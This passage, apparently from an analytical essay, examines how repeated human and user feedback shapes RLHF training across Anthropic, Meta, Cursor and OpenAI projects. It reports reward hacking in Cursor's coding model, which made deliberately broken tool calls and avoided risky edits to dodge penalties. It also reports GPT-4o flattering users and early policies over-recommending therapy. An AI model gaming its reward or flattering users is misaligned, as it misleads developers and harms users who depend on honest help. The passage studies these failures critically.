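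The harmlessness data contained few thoughtful answers to harmful requests, because crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful response, which then continued the conversation. More labelling of the same kind would not have filled this gap. Some early policies recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure, and their harmlessness scores lay at the upper edge of the training data. The researchers partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and they planned to ask crowdworkers to pick the best response instead of the more harmful one.

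### Llama 2 and Llama 3

A year later, Meta collected human preferences on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 14 weekly batches totalling 1.4 million comparisons, in addition to public datasets. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as more annotators joined and became faster. Meta kept the old comparisons, but because of this growth the first seven batches supplied only 20% of the total and the last three supplied 45%. With equal batches, those shares would have been 50% and 21%, so Meta's pool contained a much larger share of recent comparisons than pooling usually implies.

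Meta's researchers argue that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly once the policy's responses change, so developers should collect comparisons from the latest model before each new round of tuning. They support this by citing earlier work. In their own measurements, accuracy rose as the weekly data accumulated and had not plateaued by the end.

Annotators also rated how strongly they preferred the response they chose. The table gives the percentage of choices that the final reward models predicted correctly.

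| Reward model and test data | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |

As the models improved, the share of near ties rose sharply. This alone can lower a reward model's overall accuracy, even if its accuracy on each kind of pair stays the same. If each of the four ratings made up a quarter of the pairs, the helpfulness model would be right 66% of the time. If near ties grew to half of the pairs, and the three stronger ratings made up 25%, 15% and 10%, it would be right only 61% of the time. A developer who tracks accuracy from batch to batch needs to separate this effect from staleness.

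Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model. Up to the fourth, it sampled several responses per prompt from the latest model and fine-tuned on the one with the highest reward. It later added PPO. The third version, trained only on samples from the second, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. *Llama 2* reports that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but gives no figures. In this case old data helped the policy keep a skill, whereas in Wolf and colleagues' simulations it improved the reward model.

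To check for overoptimisation, the researchers also scored the policy with a more general reward model, trained on public preference data. Its scores did not diverge from those of the main reward models, and the researchers suggest that the repeated updates may have helped. The check was only partly independent because the main reward models had also trained on public data. The measured progress also depended on the judge. GPT-4 preferred the latest version to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. On a different set of prompts, human raters preferred the largest model 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

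The loss of variety depended on the prompt. After RLHF, the model gave increasingly uniform answers to factual questions, even at high sampling temperatures, but its responses to creative prompts stayed more diverse. This is less worrying for later rounds than an equal loss across all prompts, since a factual question often has one right answer.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of human preference collection for models with up to 405 billion parameters. After each round, Meta deployed several models, trained on different data or with different recipes, and annotators compared responses from two of them. Annotators could also edit the preferred response, which gave some prompts a third, better one. Meta trained the reward model on all comparisons so far but used mainly the newest batches for DPO, so that the DPO data stayed close to the policy being trained. This division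 makes sense because a reward model benefits from varied comparisons, while DPO may learn little from responses the current policy would no longer write.

In both kinds of training, Meta discarded pairs in which the annotator had only a slight preference. Bai and colleagues had dropped only the weakest category. This filtering removes noise, but it also exaggerates reward gaps. Suppose a rater perceives the true gap plus the kind of noise that Bradley-Terry implies, and the developer keeps a judgement only if the perceived gap exceeds 1 in either direction. If two responses differ in reward by 0.5, the developer keeps 56% of judgements, and the better response wins 67% of these, compared with 62% without filtering. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.73 instead of 0.5. For this pair, that has the same effect on the policy as cutting $\beta$ by nearly a third.

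### Raters and prompts change too

Most theory assumes fixed prompts and raters whose standards never change. Human-labelled loops break both assumptions.

In Anthropic's project, about 20 people initially produced 80% of the data. As the group changed and gained experience, its members may have made more unusual requests, because the researchers discouraged repetition. Their expectations may have changed as well. In a later test, the Elo scores of the early models were closer together than in an earlier one. Bai and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in how they sampled responses, but also mention that the workers had become used to better models by then.

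When rating standards change, old labels can become misleading, and reweighting the responses can't correct this. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time in one round and 40% in the next, after the developer revises the guidelines. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons from both rounds predicts 55%, which matches neither round and still favours A. Dropping the old comparisons would fix this, but it would also discard any information they contain about other responses.

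Developers deliberately make the prompts harder over time. Meta asked its Llama 2 annotators to start with simple requests and move on to harder ones, and responses to the newer prompts received lower reward scores on average. For Llama 3, Meta raised the complexity of the prompts after each round to target the model's weaknesses. The average reward can therefore fall even as the model improves, so scores from different rounds are comparable only on a fixed set of prompts.

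Agreement between raters was modest. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of some 320 comparisons, which they call poor compared with similar projects. In *Llama 2*, three people rated each pair of responses, and their agreement was measured with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 for safety violations and from 0.37 to 0.55 for helpfulness, where agreement was lowest when the two models were about equally good.

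Low agreement between raters can come from noise as well as from different preferences. Under Bradley-Terry, two raters with identical preferences agree with probability $\sigma(\Delta)^2+\sigma(-\Delta)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. This probability is 79% for a gap of 2 and 53% for a gap of 0.5. If all of Anthropic's test pairs had been equally hard, a gap of 1.1 would have produced 63% agreement between raters with the same preferences. To separate noise from different preferences, developers would have to show the same pair to the same person more than once.

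Labelling also becomes more expensive as responses improve. Settling a comparison takes about 40 votes when the responses are half a point apart, but about 1,100 when the gap is 0.1 points.

### Training on live users

Users of a deployed product supply feedback without a paid annotator. *CharacterFlywheel* describes in detail how Meta combined user feedback with paid annotation. Between January 2024 and September 2025, Meta built 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the company selected conversations from real traffic, asked trained annotators to rank alternative responses by how engaging they were, and retrained both the reward models and the chat model.

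Meta resampled and filtered the traffic before training on it. It limited each character to 3% of the conversations, required first turns to make up at least 10%, and used further sampling to match the rest to the traffic or to chosen targets. It also removed pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, to stop the reward model from learning those shortcuts. These steps give the developer some control over which shifts reach the training data. But pairs of similar length contain little information about how length affects quality, so the comparisons offer little protection if the policy starts writing much longer responses.

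The annotators' choices remained the main reward because user behaviour was a noisy signal even after heavy filtering. Meta built models to predict five kinds of user reaction, including emoji responses and written complaints, but used only the models for whether the user replied within ten minutes and whether they gave a thumbs-up. It used these two only to select responses for fine-tuning. The structured questions for annotators also changed as new features arrived and new faults appeared. Only two questions stayed throughout: whether the response was an unjustified refusal, and whether it repeated a stock pattern or phrase.

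In week-long tests with randomly selected users, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement over the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Over the whole project, violations of characters' instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Because users were randomly assigned, the engagement results are good evidence that the new versions caused the increases. But the tests don't isolate the effect of fresh preferences, because the versions also differed in other ways, such as image generation, which contributed significantly. Higher engagement also doesn't necessarily mean that users are better off.

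Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, runs a much faster loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The reward comes from users' behaviour, such as whether they keep the model's edits, rather than from pairwise choices. The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. Because the signal is noisy, each update uses billions of tokens. Each new version must also pass automated tests before release.

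In a test on users, edits survived in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. Cursor had earlier used a similar loop for its autocomplete feature, where it had data for the next step 1.5 to 2 hours after releasing a version. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions for the same amount of typing, so the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

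Fresh data did not prevent the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and the model has a 20% chance of solving a task. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call is discarded and earns no penalty. Training makes the attempt less likely, which makes the broken call more likely. The model learned to make broken calls on hard tasks, until Cursor counted them as failures. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since the reward could not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that the rate of edits was falling.

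Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users than on a benchmark, and that each one serves as a bug report. This argument holds only if someone notices the trick and users dislike the result.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

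OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its chat models on several rewards at once, covering correctness, safety, adherence to its written guidelines and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

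When several rewards conflict, a small change in their weights can have a large effect. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a plain one, while user ratings put it 0.5 points above. Raising the weight on user ratings from 60% to 70%, with the rest on the main reward, moves the combined gap from −0.1 to +0.05. At $\beta=0.1$, this multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by 4.5.

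Automated evaluations before release showed no problem, though none of them measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users.

OpenAI's account covers a single update with a new reward signal, whereas in drift across rounds, each version's responses would shape the feedback that trains the next. OpenAI doesn't specify which model's responses were rated. Its explanation is plausible, but OpenAI describes no test that removed the new signal and kept the other changes.

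The case shows a limit of repeated collection. Fresh labels correct a reward model that has misjudged what raters want. Here, raters judging one answer at a time favoured the behaviour that OpenAI later withdrew, so asking them again could have reinforced it. OpenAI also noticed that prompts had shifted, with people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This made flattery more dangerous than the company had assumed in its evaluations.

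### A habit that spread between model generations

A later case is a closer example of drift across rounds. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several generations of its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions.

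The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined. During training, use of these words grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses generated without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to responses generated with them. Some of the models' responses were then used as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

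OpenAI concludes that reused responses created a feedback loop. The evidence is consistent with this, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected the model directly. Training the same model without the reused examples would separate the two explanations. The loop also involved fine-tuning data and a specially designed reward, so it is weak evidence of how often repeated human comparisons would catch such a habit. A rater who sees one response at a time has no reason to object to a single harmless mention of a goblin.

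### Where programs have replaced raters

For tasks with checkable answers, developers now rely heavily on programs instead of preferences to judge responses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* shows this change already under way. Training the largest model on code it had written did not help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran the generated programs through automatic checks and tests, returned the errors to the model, and kept only the dialogues that ended in a passing solution. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Such tests remain valid when the policy changes, though a policy can still exploit a badly written one.

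According to Jackson and colleagues, by 2026 developers trained coding models primarily in simulated programming environments. Cursor added live feedback because users are much harder to simulate accurately than computers. *CharacterFlywheel* points out that the goals of social chat are subjective and have no comparable automatic check, so human preferences remain central. General assistants fall between these cases. OpenAI lists correctness and users' approval among the rewards for ChatGPT but does not give their weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the training still depends on preferences.

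Longer tasks will also change the remaining human feedback. Cursor's users currently react within about an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect people to increasingly leave the model to work alone and return every few hours. Each update would then use fewer judgements, but each judgement would cover a finished piece of work.
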